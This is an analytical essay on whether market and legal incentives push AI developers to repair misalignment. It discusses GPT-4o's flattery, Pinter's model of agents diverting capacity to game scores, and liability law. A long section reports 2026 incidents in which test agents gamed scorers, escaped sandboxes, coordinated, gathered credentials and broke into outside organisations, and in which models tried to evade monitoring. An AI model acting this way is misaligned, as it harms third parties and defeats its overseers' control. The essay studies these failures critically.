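If each of the five steps succeeded for 80 percent of the faults that reached it, developers would repair only about a third of all faults. They probably do much better with everyday faults. But the number of faults repaired is a poor guide to risk, because a developer could repair 99 out of 100 and remove none of the risk of catastrophe if only the remaining fault could cause one.

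### The flattering GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive decisions. VentureBeat (2025) reported that it also supported delusions.

OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage flattery, so this was misalignment, though of a mild kind. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) he found it concerning that OpenAI had released a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it".

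Customers' approval helped produce the fault. OpenAI trains its models by scoring their answers on several measures, such as whether they are correct, helpful and safe. The update added a measure based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the main measure, which had been limiting flattery.

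The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific pre-release test for flattery, although its staff had been discussing the problem for some time. It released the update because the users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI fixed the problem quickly. It finished releasing the update on a Friday. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. By then many users had complained, and former executives and AI experts had criticized the update. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the programmer Simon Willison said he had heard from several journalists who wanted to write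 about it. He also quoted the company's admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

The case is good evidence that public complaint can end a visible fault within days. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported 500 million weekly users, so somebody was bound to object. But people had to recognise flattery as a fault before they could object to it, and users who enjoy it may be the least likely to complain. A model that flattered more mildly might have pleased its users just as much without causing a scandal. OpenAI could also fix the problem easily by restoring a version that people already trusted, which a developer can't do if all its earlier models share the fault.

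OpenAI's account also shows that its release testing was stricter about misuse than about misalignment, the opposite of what the argument from incentives predicts. The safety tests that could block a release at the time dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for deception and invented facts, but mainly to track progress. After the withdrawal, it promised to let deception, unreliability and similar faults block a release even when users liked the model. Commercial embarrassment did lead to a better rule, but only after a fault that everyone could see.

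### Systems that only appear to do well

In March 2021, the AI researcher Andrew Critch published *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, which contains several stories about human extinction. In some of them, companies hand management over to AI systems because automated companies negotiate and trade faster. The companies come to supply one another with everything they need. Their boards can no longer tell whether the companies are serving people or just keeping them content. Eventually the companies use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

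Paul Christiano disputed the lesson of these stories in the comments. Critch wanted more researchers to work on cooperation between companies and between countries. He thought that making a single AI system do what its owner wants needed less outside help, because trillion-dollar companies would be trying hard to do it anyway. Christiano answered that the companies in the story had tried and failed. He said that few people were working on the problem yet, and that a research field is hard to expand quickly if AI progress turns out to be fast. He also doubted that customers would insist on a real solution, because for many purposes they would be reasonably happy with a misaligned system that seemed to do a good job, kept the board happy and passed the best audits people could understand.

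Critch and Christiano disagreed about whether such a system is misaligned. Critch imagined an automated chief executive that regularly consults its board. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the system to manage without them, although the system may warn that it will then follow the board's wishes less closely. Every board would like the others to slow down too, but they never reach an agreement. Critch saw this mainly as a failure to bargain, since the system was following orders. Christiano considered a system that keeps its owners content with each decision while drifting away from what they want a standard example of misalignment. If the shareholders end up with no company and no drinking water, it is hard to argue that the system did what they intended. But if a board understood the danger and went ahead because its competitors did, that would be closer to structural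 risk.

Critch did think that reliability matters to companies, but only until a system is reliable enough to give its owner an advantage over competitors. At that point, he thought, they use it. Keeping humanity safe may take far more reliability than that, and no single buyer has a reason to pay for the difference, so even strong commercial pressure can stop too early. Critch and Christiano differed over which research would help most, but neither expected ordinary competition to make AI safe enough.

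Another participant was more hopeful about governments. The United States and China regulate companies for much less serious reasons than extinction, and they could force everyone to slow down if their own AI advisers warned them of the danger. This could work only if the advisers were honest, which would require someone to have already solved a good part of alignment.

A reader of Aschenbrenner's essay on winning the race to advanced AI had the same worry. The reader argued that companies will pay for research that prevents another embarrassment like Bing's threats to its users, so that research is the least likely to be neglected. Customers don't ask for research on models that deceive their developers or detect when they are being tested. The reader also feared that fixing the visible faults would convince people that the hidden ones were fixed too. This is a good reason to spend more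 on the hidden faults, but it isn't evidence that they are common.

A second reader replied that Aschenbrenner was relying on the public's power to block a release, not on customers. But this reader thought good rules on releasing models would be hard to write, and that rules on developing them would eventually be necessary and much harder to write.

### Shah's answer

Rohin Shah's answer to the problem of hidden faults depends on his expectation that researchers will first catch weaker systems being deceptive. When AI Impacts asked him in 2019 whether researchers might fail to recognise deception, he accepted that they could mistake it for an ordinary error and said he had no particular argument that this couldn't happen.

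Shah also expected capable systems to become easier to interpret. A narrow system can rely on odd patterns that work only for its own task, but one that deals with the whole world would probably need many of the concepts that people use. If deception is one of those concepts, researchers might find the part of the network that responds to it. He said this was mostly an intuition.

In one of his examples, which resembles Critch's stories, people might gradually hand the economy over to AI systems that run it better, until humans no longer have much say in anything. No system would have to deceive anyone, so there might be no single failure for researchers to investigate.

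In his more recent interview with 80,000 Hours, Shah said researchers can already work on supervising a model whose reasoning is hard to follow and on understanding what happens inside it. But at some point, he said, AI systems will go from too weak to take over to strong enough, and the methods that worked before that point will have to keep working after it.

This is a reasonable answer to the claim that nobody can prepare for hidden faults, but it gives weaker support to the claim that the market will deal with them. In Shah's account, researchers do the early work by looking for problems that no customer has reported, and their employer has to be willing to pay for it.

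Shah also suggested strengthening the commercial pressure by having outside experts with good access to the companies examine their safety practices and publish what they find. His favorite existing example is AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that Zach Stein-Perlman runs by himself, which rates companies on how well they guard against severe catastrophes. If the companies came to accept the ratings as fair, they might compete to advertise themselves as the safest. Experts would notice what customers can't, but customers would still have to care about the ratings, and Shah wasn't sure the scorecard was having any useful effect yet.

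### What three developers published

A count of research papers gives some idea of what the companies chose to work on. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) covers 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. It assigns each paper to the category that fits it best.

| Subject | Papers | Share |
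|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 31 | 39% |
| Interpretability (understanding a model's internal workings) | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness (good behavior on unusual inputs) | 10 | 13% |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 9 | 11% |
| Power-seeking | 3 | 4% |
| Honesty | 3 | 4% |
| Systems that are safe by design | 2 | 3% |
| Removing dangerous abilities | 2 | 3% |
| Deliberately built examples of misalignment | 1 | 1% |
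| Interactions between AI systems | 0 | 0% |
| Controlling AI systems that may be misaligned | 0 | 0% |

The largest category of papers, on training with human feedback, also has the clearest commercial value. Researchers first developed this training to make AI safer, and it also made chatbots more helpful. Only one paper was about deliberately building a deceptive or otherwise misaligned model, which researchers can use to test whether their methods would catch one that arose by accident. Nobody had published on the interactions between AI systems that worried Critch.

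Delaney and colleagues also asked whether each kind of research would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulations or make its products more useful. They expected these incentives to stay weak for three neglected subjects: deliberately built examples of misalignment, interactions between AI systems, and systems that are safe by design.

The figures fit the view that companies favor research that pays, but not perfectly. Interpretability research, which might expose a hidden aim that no customer would notice, accounted for almost a quarter of the papers. The human-feedback category also included methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, such as debate, in which two copies of a model criticize each other's arguments and a person decides between them. These methods were too undeveloped to improve the companies' reputations much, so the 39 percent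 includes some work without an immediate commercial reward.

A count of papers is also a rough measure of effort. It gives a small experiment the same weight as a large project, and it leaves out research the companies did not publish, which might include work that would help their competitors. Some categories, such as removing dangerous abilities, have more to do with misuse than with misalignment.

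### Pinter's model

Markets might restrain a misaligned AI system even if nobody repairs it. Gabor Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, studies this possibility with a mathematical model in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026). The paper gives his own views, not the bank's.

In the model, each company owns a fixed amount of computing capacity, *A*, and an AI agent decides how to use it. The agent puts part of the capacity into useful work and diverts the rest, *b*, to an unauthorized task that earns it a score. For example, a programming agent might spend its time on passing tests instead of writing software that works. The owner can't control the split and doesn't value the score. The agent values both the score and the company's profit, and chooses *b* to make this total as large as possible:

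*m* × Π(*A* − *b*) + *f*(*b*)

Here Π is the company's profit from the capacity left for useful work, and *f* is the agent's score on the unauthorized task. *m* is the share of that profit the company can expect to keep, given the risk of a disaster that hits every company at once. The agent adds together its score and the profit it expects the company to keep.

If the agent diverts anything, it stops at the point where one more unit would gain as much in score as it loses in expected profit:

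*m* × (profit from one more useful unit) = ψ / (*b*₀ + *b*)

The right-hand side is the extra score from one more diverted unit. ψ is the weight the agent puts on the score, and *b*₀ determines how quickly the extra score shrinks as the agent diverts more.

Prices restrain the agent through the left-hand side, because the more capacity agents divert, the more profit they give up by diverting more. When agents everywhere divert capacity, useful AI work becomes scarce, so each remaining unit is worth more. Companies also need fewer workers, so wages fall, which makes useful AI work more profitable still. With the production figures in Pinter's main example, halving useful capacity raises the value of one more useful unit by 59 percent if wages stay the same, and by 74 percent once they have fallen.

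Shared risk, by contrast, increases diversion. Pinter assumes that diversion makes the common disaster more likely, because an agent's unauthorized acts can damage other companies. The disaster would destroy profits but not the agent's score. As it becomes more likely, *m* falls and useful work becomes less attractive, so agents divert more, which makes the disaster still more likely.

The same economy can therefore settle in very different states. In Pinter's example, agents with identical aims may divert about 3 percent of their capacity or about 87 percent, depending on what they expect other agents to do. His formula for the risk puts the chance of disaster at about 14 percent in the first state and 99 percent in the second. (He chose the figures to show that this can happen, not to describe the real economy, and in the example a disaster destroys 99 percent of output.)

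An agent that puts little weight on the score may divert nothing, because useful work always pays better. Prices have changed its behavior, but its aims are still misaligned. For some values of ψ, the same agent would divert a great deal if it expected others to do so. An owner who saw only its good behavior could easily conclude that nothing needed repair.

Investors add to the danger because each ignores the risk that his own purchases create. An owner who buys more computing capacity considers the cost and the extra profit but treats the chance of a common disaster as fixed, since one company hardly affects it. When every company buys more, the agents divert more and the chance rises for everyone. In one of Pinter's examples, companies install 1 unit of capacity each when about 0.86 would be best for people. This result can reverse with two industries, because more AI in making electronic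 devices can make software relatively scarce and so more valuable, which gives software agents a reason to return to useful work.

An extension of the model bears more directly on how much companies will spend on alignment. Owners can pay for checks, such as hidden tests, that make the score harder to earn by cheating. They don't necessarily buy too few checks, because when every company checks more, useful production grows, wages rise and useful AI work becomes less profitable, which cancels part of the benefit. But in the one-industry version, moving a little money from computing capacity to checks makes people better off, because it reduces diversion and the risk of disaster without reducing useful output.

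Even with this extension, Pinter's model describes how AI agents divide their capacity, not how developers set their research budgets. Companies in the model can't switch to a developer whose agents divert less, so it leaves out the loss of customers on which the repair process depends. Pinter suggests adding such switching later as another source of discipline. Owners also know exactly what their agents want, so the model can't show what happens when an agent conceals its aims. And prices restrain the agent only because it values its company's profit. An agent that cared only about the unauthorized task would have no reason to return to useful work, however profitable that work was.

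The paper's estimates of actual danger are weak evidence. Pinter asked four AI models, three times each, about an imaginary group of 10,000 software companies over one year. Their answers supplied three parameters of the paper's model: the weight that agents put on the score, how sharply diversion raises the risk, and the share of income that would survive a disaster. He chose the rest himself. Using the AI models' central answers, agents divert between 1 and 7 percent of capacity, and the chance of a disaster is between 0.1 and 1.3 percent.

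Diversion is low almost entirely because the AI models had already guessed that agents would divert little even without any shared risk. Accounting for the risk raised diversion by at most 0.13 percentage points. The AI models also supplied 36 alternative scenarios, and in two of them the chance of disaster was about 68 and 83 percent. A disaster means the loss of at least 5 percent of output, which could happen without any deaths. Pinter suggests that economists could next estimate the model from data on how much capacity real agents divert and how they respond to prices.

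## How developers responded in 2026 to unauthorized acts by their own AI agents

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers during tests, which neither company had intended. Earlier arguments about whether developers would accept losses to fix misalignment had to rely on forecasts or on milder faults, such as GPT-4o's flattery. If the argument from incentives is right, the companies should have caught the fault early, accepted real losses to repair it, and given up more to do so than they did to prevent misuse in the same months.

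### The attack on Hugging Face

On July 16, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Hugging Face had contained the attack and reported it to law enforcement but did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On July 19, OpenAI received an alert about unusual activity inside its own network. Its investigators connected the two events on July 20, and on July 21 OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had carried out the attack.

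OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a test of how well AI can find and exploit software flaws. Each agent, a copy of a model, worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that was supposed to have no internet access. OpenAI had left off the safeguards it gives customers to measure everything the models could do. Agents reached the internet on July 8 and broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13, obtaining passwords and some internal data and copying four private collections of code. An experimental model that OpenAI never meant to sell did most of this. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, accounted for roughly 5 percent of the activity.

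Ryan Greenblatt, of the safety group Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI with two investigators from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages although OpenAI meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

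OpenAI first said the agents were trying to get the test's solutions. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the right answers anyway, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for this, so attacking Hugging Face did not improve their scores. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

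This resembles the short-term cheating that Rohin Shah expects from current training more than it resembles an attempt to take over the world. More worryingly, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting passwords and access that might be useful to the group. That is a small example of the resource-gathering that 80,000 Hours fears from power-seeking AI, though these agents were still doing it for a test. Other agents saw what was happening and refused to take part.

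OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report. METR admitted that it had tried not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators, but it stood by its conclusions. METR did not examine how well OpenAI had responded, so the evidence on that comes mostly from OpenAI.

### Two months of warnings

In May, during training, agents began leaving one another messages in a shared software service, and by May 26 they had used it to reach the internet. An OpenAI team noticed some of this at the time. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the service as a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

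On July 4 the agents' activity crashed the service. OpenAI took it offline the next day, cancelled the agents' passwords and blocked the routes they had used. It resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7. By July 8, agents had found another way to exchange messages and reach the internet.

Shah correctly forecast that small failures would come first, but he also expected researchers to trace each one to its cause, and OpenAI did not. When the agents broke something OpenAI needed, it quickly repaired the service but did not address the agents' behavior. The leaders of the July repair did not realise that the agents were cooperating, even though other staff had seen the message board weeks earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warning signs.

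OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning and flag dangerous plans, and they could have prevented the attack. When it later ran them on records of the incident, it found they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. But it had not been using them on these tests. It had concentrated on training runs and on agents its own staff used, where it thought the danger was greatest.

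The fault was also a side effect of persistence, which customers want because an agent that gives up easily is of little use on a long task. OpenAI had trained the experimental model to be highly persistent. Some agents had also earned rewards during training for getting around obstacles in unintended ways, and they did this more often as training went on. Customers could not have complained about the fault because they did not have access to the model.

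### Anthropic's three breaches

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. The review began on July 23 and covered 141,006 test runs. By the next day, Anthropic had found three cases in which Claude had broken into a real organisation, the earliest in April. It began contacting the organisations on July 27 and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on July 30. By then it had reached only two of the three, and neither had noticed the break-in.

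Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that ran the test environment, had left the connection open, so Claude reached the internet without forcing its way out of a sandbox. It then treated real computers as part of the exercise. The three models responded differently to evidence that the targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that they were real and carried on, reaching a database with several hundred rows of a company's data. Claude Mythos 5 suspected that they were real but reasoned that it was in a simulation after all, and published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems. An unreleased research model stopped, though later than Anthropic would have liked.

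Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported another case, in which Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions during a test. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so a connection left open by mistake could not explain those actions. By the end of the month, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also named two alignment faults: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. In a later assessment, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe.

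Anthropic knew about both faults and had described them in documents published with earlier models, but it sold the models anyway. Buck Shlegeris feared this kind of neglect. Anthropic says the safeguards on its commercial models would have blocked the attacks, but blocking an attack doesn't remove the model's tendency to attempt it.

### What the companies gave up

OpenAI blocked all runs of ExploitGym. By July 25 it had stopped all work on the experimental model and on models derived from it. It then paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for success, on the latest models it meant to release. The pause lasted two weeks, but OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold until August 28.

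OpenAI also moved staff to security and alignment, and began requiring monitoring whenever its most capable models use tools in training or tests. Staff are expected to pause the work if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), monitoring takes roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors. Unlike the delay from a pause, this use of computing power continues for as long as the monitoring does.

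Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and briefly halted its own. It also suspended its riskier reinforcement-learning tasks for several weeks, making it the second of the leading developers to announce such a pause, as Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune.

Anthropic made some of its sacrifices before it knew about any break-in. In February it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model was learning to game its rewards. In April it stopped all changes to its training tasks for about a month and found problems in more than a tenth of the tasks. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new features. The engineers' work was partly meant to prevent theft, but the rollback and the freeze were mainly about misalignment, and no outsider had forced either.

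Neither company's account gives a dollar figure for these losses. Two weeks is about a ninth of the four-month lead that Epoch AI estimated for the best closed models over open-weight ones, so OpenAI would not have lost its position through a pause of that length. But the losses are hard to call trivial, because both companies were competing for the same customers and releasing new models every few weeks.

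### Whether they repaired the cause

Both companies looked for the cause of their agents' unauthorized acts. They could not fix the problem by restoring an earlier model, as OpenAI could after the scandal over GPT-4o's flattery, because the behavior came from the way they train all their models.

Anthropic tested the cause it most suspected by training a model on 80 of its own training tasks that let models cheat. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked outside systems, and tried to evade the monitoring meant to stop it. Anthropic's public models misbehaved less in the same simulations. This is good evidence that training on tasks that reward cheating can produce the dangerous behavior, though Anthropic doubts that it is the only cause.

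Anthropic also said such tasks had remained in training because, by the spring of 2026, it was producing new tasks faster than it could check them. In some cases, its monitors flagged a faulty task but a human reviewer dismissed the warning.

OpenAI began rewarding models for stopping when a task is impossible. It then built a test from ExploitGym's hardest tasks to see whether a model would attack the systems around it instead of solving the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its commercial safeguards, tried such attacks in 56 percent of cases, while GPT-6 Astra, the next major model, never did. The improvement is large, but the test was modelled on a known accident, and one would expect a developer to improve there first. A week after Astra's release, OpenAI cautioned in a note in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that seeing no failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

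More failures followed within weeks. In *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026), the Press Trust of India reported that an agent in training had bypassed OpenAI's internet restrictions on September 20 and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites.

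OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of misalignment, before any customer had used it. The company had planned to release the model to the public in October, but in internal tests it did not reliably stay within its permissions, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Reuters summarised in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). Shah had warned that a model's tendency to misbehave can change considerably between versions, and this looks like an example.

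### The restricted release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI was limiting misuse in the same months. On August 7 it said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability, the highest in its safety rules. It slowed work on the model until it had better safeguards, as those rules required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that no leading developer had previously slowed a model publicly over cyber concerns.

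On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released the model two days later but limited its most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers, with a wider group of defenders to follow. It also trained Astra to refuse more requests. In tests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

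These safeguards make the product worse for some honest customers. OpenAI expected them to slow or stop some legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. It accepted this drawback before anyone had used Astra to attack anything, which one would not expect from the argument from incentives.

The table lists the main sacrifices of 2026 and what prompted each one.

| Sacrifice | Main aim | What prompted it |
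|---|---|---|
| Anthropic discards three days of training (February) | Misalignment | Signs of cheating in training |
| Anthropic freezes its training tasks for a month (April) | Misalignment | Problems found in training |
| OpenAI abandons its experimental model (July) | Misalignment | Attack on Hugging Face |
| Anthropic pauses tests and risky training (July and August) | Misalignment | Break-ins at outside organisations |
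| OpenAI pauses training for two weeks (summer) | Both | Attack on Hugging Face, and Astra's abilities |
| OpenAI restricts Astra's cyber functions (September) | Misuse | Tests of Astra's abilities |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Misalignment | Internal tests |

More rows concern misalignment, but that doesn't prove developers have a stronger incentive to address it. A short list can't show how much each item cost, and it leaves out the routine, year-round work of trust-and-safety teams. Some measures also address both risks. OpenAI wrote that Astra needed protection against malicious users and against the model's own unauthorized actions, and it delayed the model to prepare for both.

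OpenAI had written down in advance what level of ability would require it to slow down, so it could act on GPT-6.1 Astra before an accident. Its rules for stopping a run because of the agents' behavior were less clear, and in June staff let an ExploitGym test continue. OpenAI's decision to shelve Astra suggests that this had changed by September.

### Competition as a limit on caution

Pausing costs a developer more when its competitors keep working. Suppose a month's pause would save a developer an expected $300 million in accident losses, whether or not its competitors pause. If everyone pauses, the delay costs each company $100 million, so the pause is worth it. A company that pauses alone also loses customers, and if this would raise the cost to $500 million, the developer will keep working.

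In February 2026, five months before the break-ins came to light, Anthropic dropped a pledge in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The August pauses were consistent with this policy, since they covered particular tests and training tasks, and most of the training soon resumed.

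By the end of August, Anthropic was saying that a company can slow its own work when speed and safety conflict, but that preventing a race between companies requires an agreement that others can verify. It wanted the industry to adopt such an agreement "as soon as possible".

In a September 12 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate across borders. ANI reported that month that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, and that Elon Musk endorsed the essay. According to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, though he said Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security.

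Anthropic took only one of Amodei's steps on its own, the one about evaluators, which slows it down little. Like the boards in Andrew Critch's story, a company may want to slow down only if the others do. Public support for an agreement is therefore weak evidence that a company will be cautious without one. A leading company might also favor a slowdown to preserve its lead. But the calls suggest that these companies' leaders doubted whether ordinary commercial incentives were enough.

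Competition did not prevent every unilateral pause, since OpenAI stopped training in the summer without waiting for anyone else. A two-week pause is easier for a company than a year-long one, and nobody yet knows what either company would do if the repair took a year.

### Two readings of the record

On the favorable reading, these companies stopped even though it was expensive, switching off a valuable model, delaying their largest training run and giving up a planned release. The experimental model had no customers, and OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or its products, so the pressure must have come from something other than dissatisfied buyers. OpenAI had its own network to protect, since the agents had taken control of part of it. Bad publicity and the prospect of government investigations may have mattered too.

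On an unfavorable reading, developers changed course only after their agents had harmed outsiders. OpenAI let an ExploitGym run continue in June and changed its approach after the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic's agents had broken into a real organisation as early as April, but the company began looking for such incidents only when OpenAI's announcement prompted it to, so its victims could have remained unaware of the break-ins.

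The companies could also hope to gain from disclosure. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins called OpenAI's statement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". A company that announces an unprecedented hack by its own models is also advertising what those models can do. Hutchins's criticism fits the first announcement better than the later reports, which describe missed warnings that would be bad publicity.

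Hugging Face had to clean up after an attack it did nothing to cause. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to build better defenses, as ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reported. The request gives a rough idea of the costs an AI developer can impose on others.

The unfavorable reading fits June and July better, but it can't explain Anthropic's rollback in February or its freeze in April, and it has trouble explaining why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests. The favorable reading is weak because the developer had already seen the fault in each of those three cases, so they provide little evidence about faults that a model hides. The Decoder reported that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies and wants independent researchers to investigate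 the most serious ones.

The agents at OpenAI were also easy to catch once someone looked. They wrote down their plans in plain words, crashed a service that people needed, and mostly tried to fool an automatic scorer rather than their human supervisors. The companies' response is fairly strong evidence that developers will make sacrifices, for at least a few weeks, to correct misalignment they can see. It doesn't show that they will sacrifice more to correct misalignment than to prevent misuse, since OpenAI restricted Astra before any attack and stopped its own agents only after one.

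## Whether liability and shared fate make developers pay for catastrophe

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, much of the cost fell on a company that had no part in the test. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality, and a lawsuit is one way to make whoever caused it pay. A developer that expects to pay for such harm has a reason to protect people who aren't its customers. Some people think developers also have a reason to be careful because their owners and staff would die with everyone else in a global catastrophe. But liability adds no further deterrent once the harm exceeds what a developer owns, and fear of death is strong only if the disaster is likely to reach the developer's own people.

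### When a criminal comes between developer and victim

An injured person in the United States can sue a developer on three main grounds. Under negligence, the developer pays if it failed to take reasonable care and that failure caused the harm. Under strict liability, it pays even if it was careful. The law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, gives the example of a neighbor whose pet tiger bites off your hand, who must pay however carefully they kept the tiger. Under product liability, a manufacturer pays for harm caused by a defect in its product, but courts have mostly declined to treat software as a product unless it is part of a physical one.

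In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) think a developer could plausibly be liable in two cases, which correspond to misalignment and misuse. In the misalignment case, a user asks a model to make money and it hacks into bank accounts, which neither the user nor the developer intended. In the misuse case, a developer releases a model without checking how criminals might use it, and a criminal uses it to write a computer worm that does millions of dollars of damage.

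In the second case, the developer has an extra defense. Courts may treat a criminal's act as an "intervening cause" that ends the developer's responsibility, particularly if the developer could not have foreseen it. AI companies will find it hard to claim that they could not foresee misuse, because they have publicly warned about it for years. But some courts have protected gun manufacturers even from lawsuits over foreseeable shootings, and van der Merwe and colleagues expect states to differ over AI in the same way.

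If an agent escapes from its developer's own tests, the developer has no criminal to blame, but after a sale it may be able to blame the customer. When a driver relying on Tesla's autopilot died in a crash in 2016, the company pointed to the driver's negligence as the more immediate cause, according to *The Foreseeability of Human–Artificial Intelligence Interactions*.

To prove negligence, victims of misaligned AI have to name a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury. Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* points out that not building the system doesn't count as one under current law. If nobody knows how to prevent a fault, the developer may owe nothing for it. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), suggests that when a model does something that would be a crime or a deliberate wrong if a person did it,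 courts should let the victim's case go to a jury without further proof of carelessness.

Victims of misuse may not get to court. If a thief steals someone's bank password, the victim may never learn that the thief used AI, let alone which company made it. So the law probably gives developers a somewhat stronger reason to prevent misalignment than misuse, at least when the harm is small enough for them to pay the damages.

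### Harm larger than the company

A person with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of harm can lose only $30,000. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) showed that such a person will take too little care, because he treats the accident as if it cost no more than he owns. Companies have the same incentive. An electric utility with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage, since it would not have to pay for most of that damage.

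AI companies are far richer than Shavell's utility, but the harm they might cause is also larger. If we value a life at $10 million, a catastrophe that kills a million people costs $10 trillion, and a 1 percent chance of it is an expected loss of $100 billion. A developer worth $1 trillion can lose at most $1 trillion, so its own expected loss is $10 billion. It would save money by refusing to spend $11 billion on a precaution that removed the risk.

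The table shows how the difference grows for a developer worth $1 trillion, if the chance of harm is always 1 percent.

| Size of the harm | Expected loss to everyone | Expected loss to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| $1 trillion | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| $10 trillion | $100 billion | $10 billion |
| $100 trillion | $1 trillion | $10 billion |

A developer could realistically be this large. In September 2026, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that OpenAI was seeking funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

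Shavell found that being unable to pay for all the harm weakens a party's incentive to take precautions, but less so under negligence than under strict liability. Suppose a developer can pay at most $1 trillion, and a precaution would halve the 1 percent risk of a $10 trillion catastrophe, reducing expected harm by $50 billion. Under strict liability, the precaution saves the developer only $5 billion on average, because it must still pay if the catastrophe happens anyway. Under negligence, a developer that takes the required precaution owes nothing, so it saves the full $10 billion it would otherwise expect to pay and would spend up to twice as much on the precaution. But this works only for precautions that a court would recognise as reasonable care, and there may be none for a kind of misalignment that researchers don't yet know how to detect. Weil prefers strict liability partly because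 it rewards developers for finding new methods as well as for using established ones.

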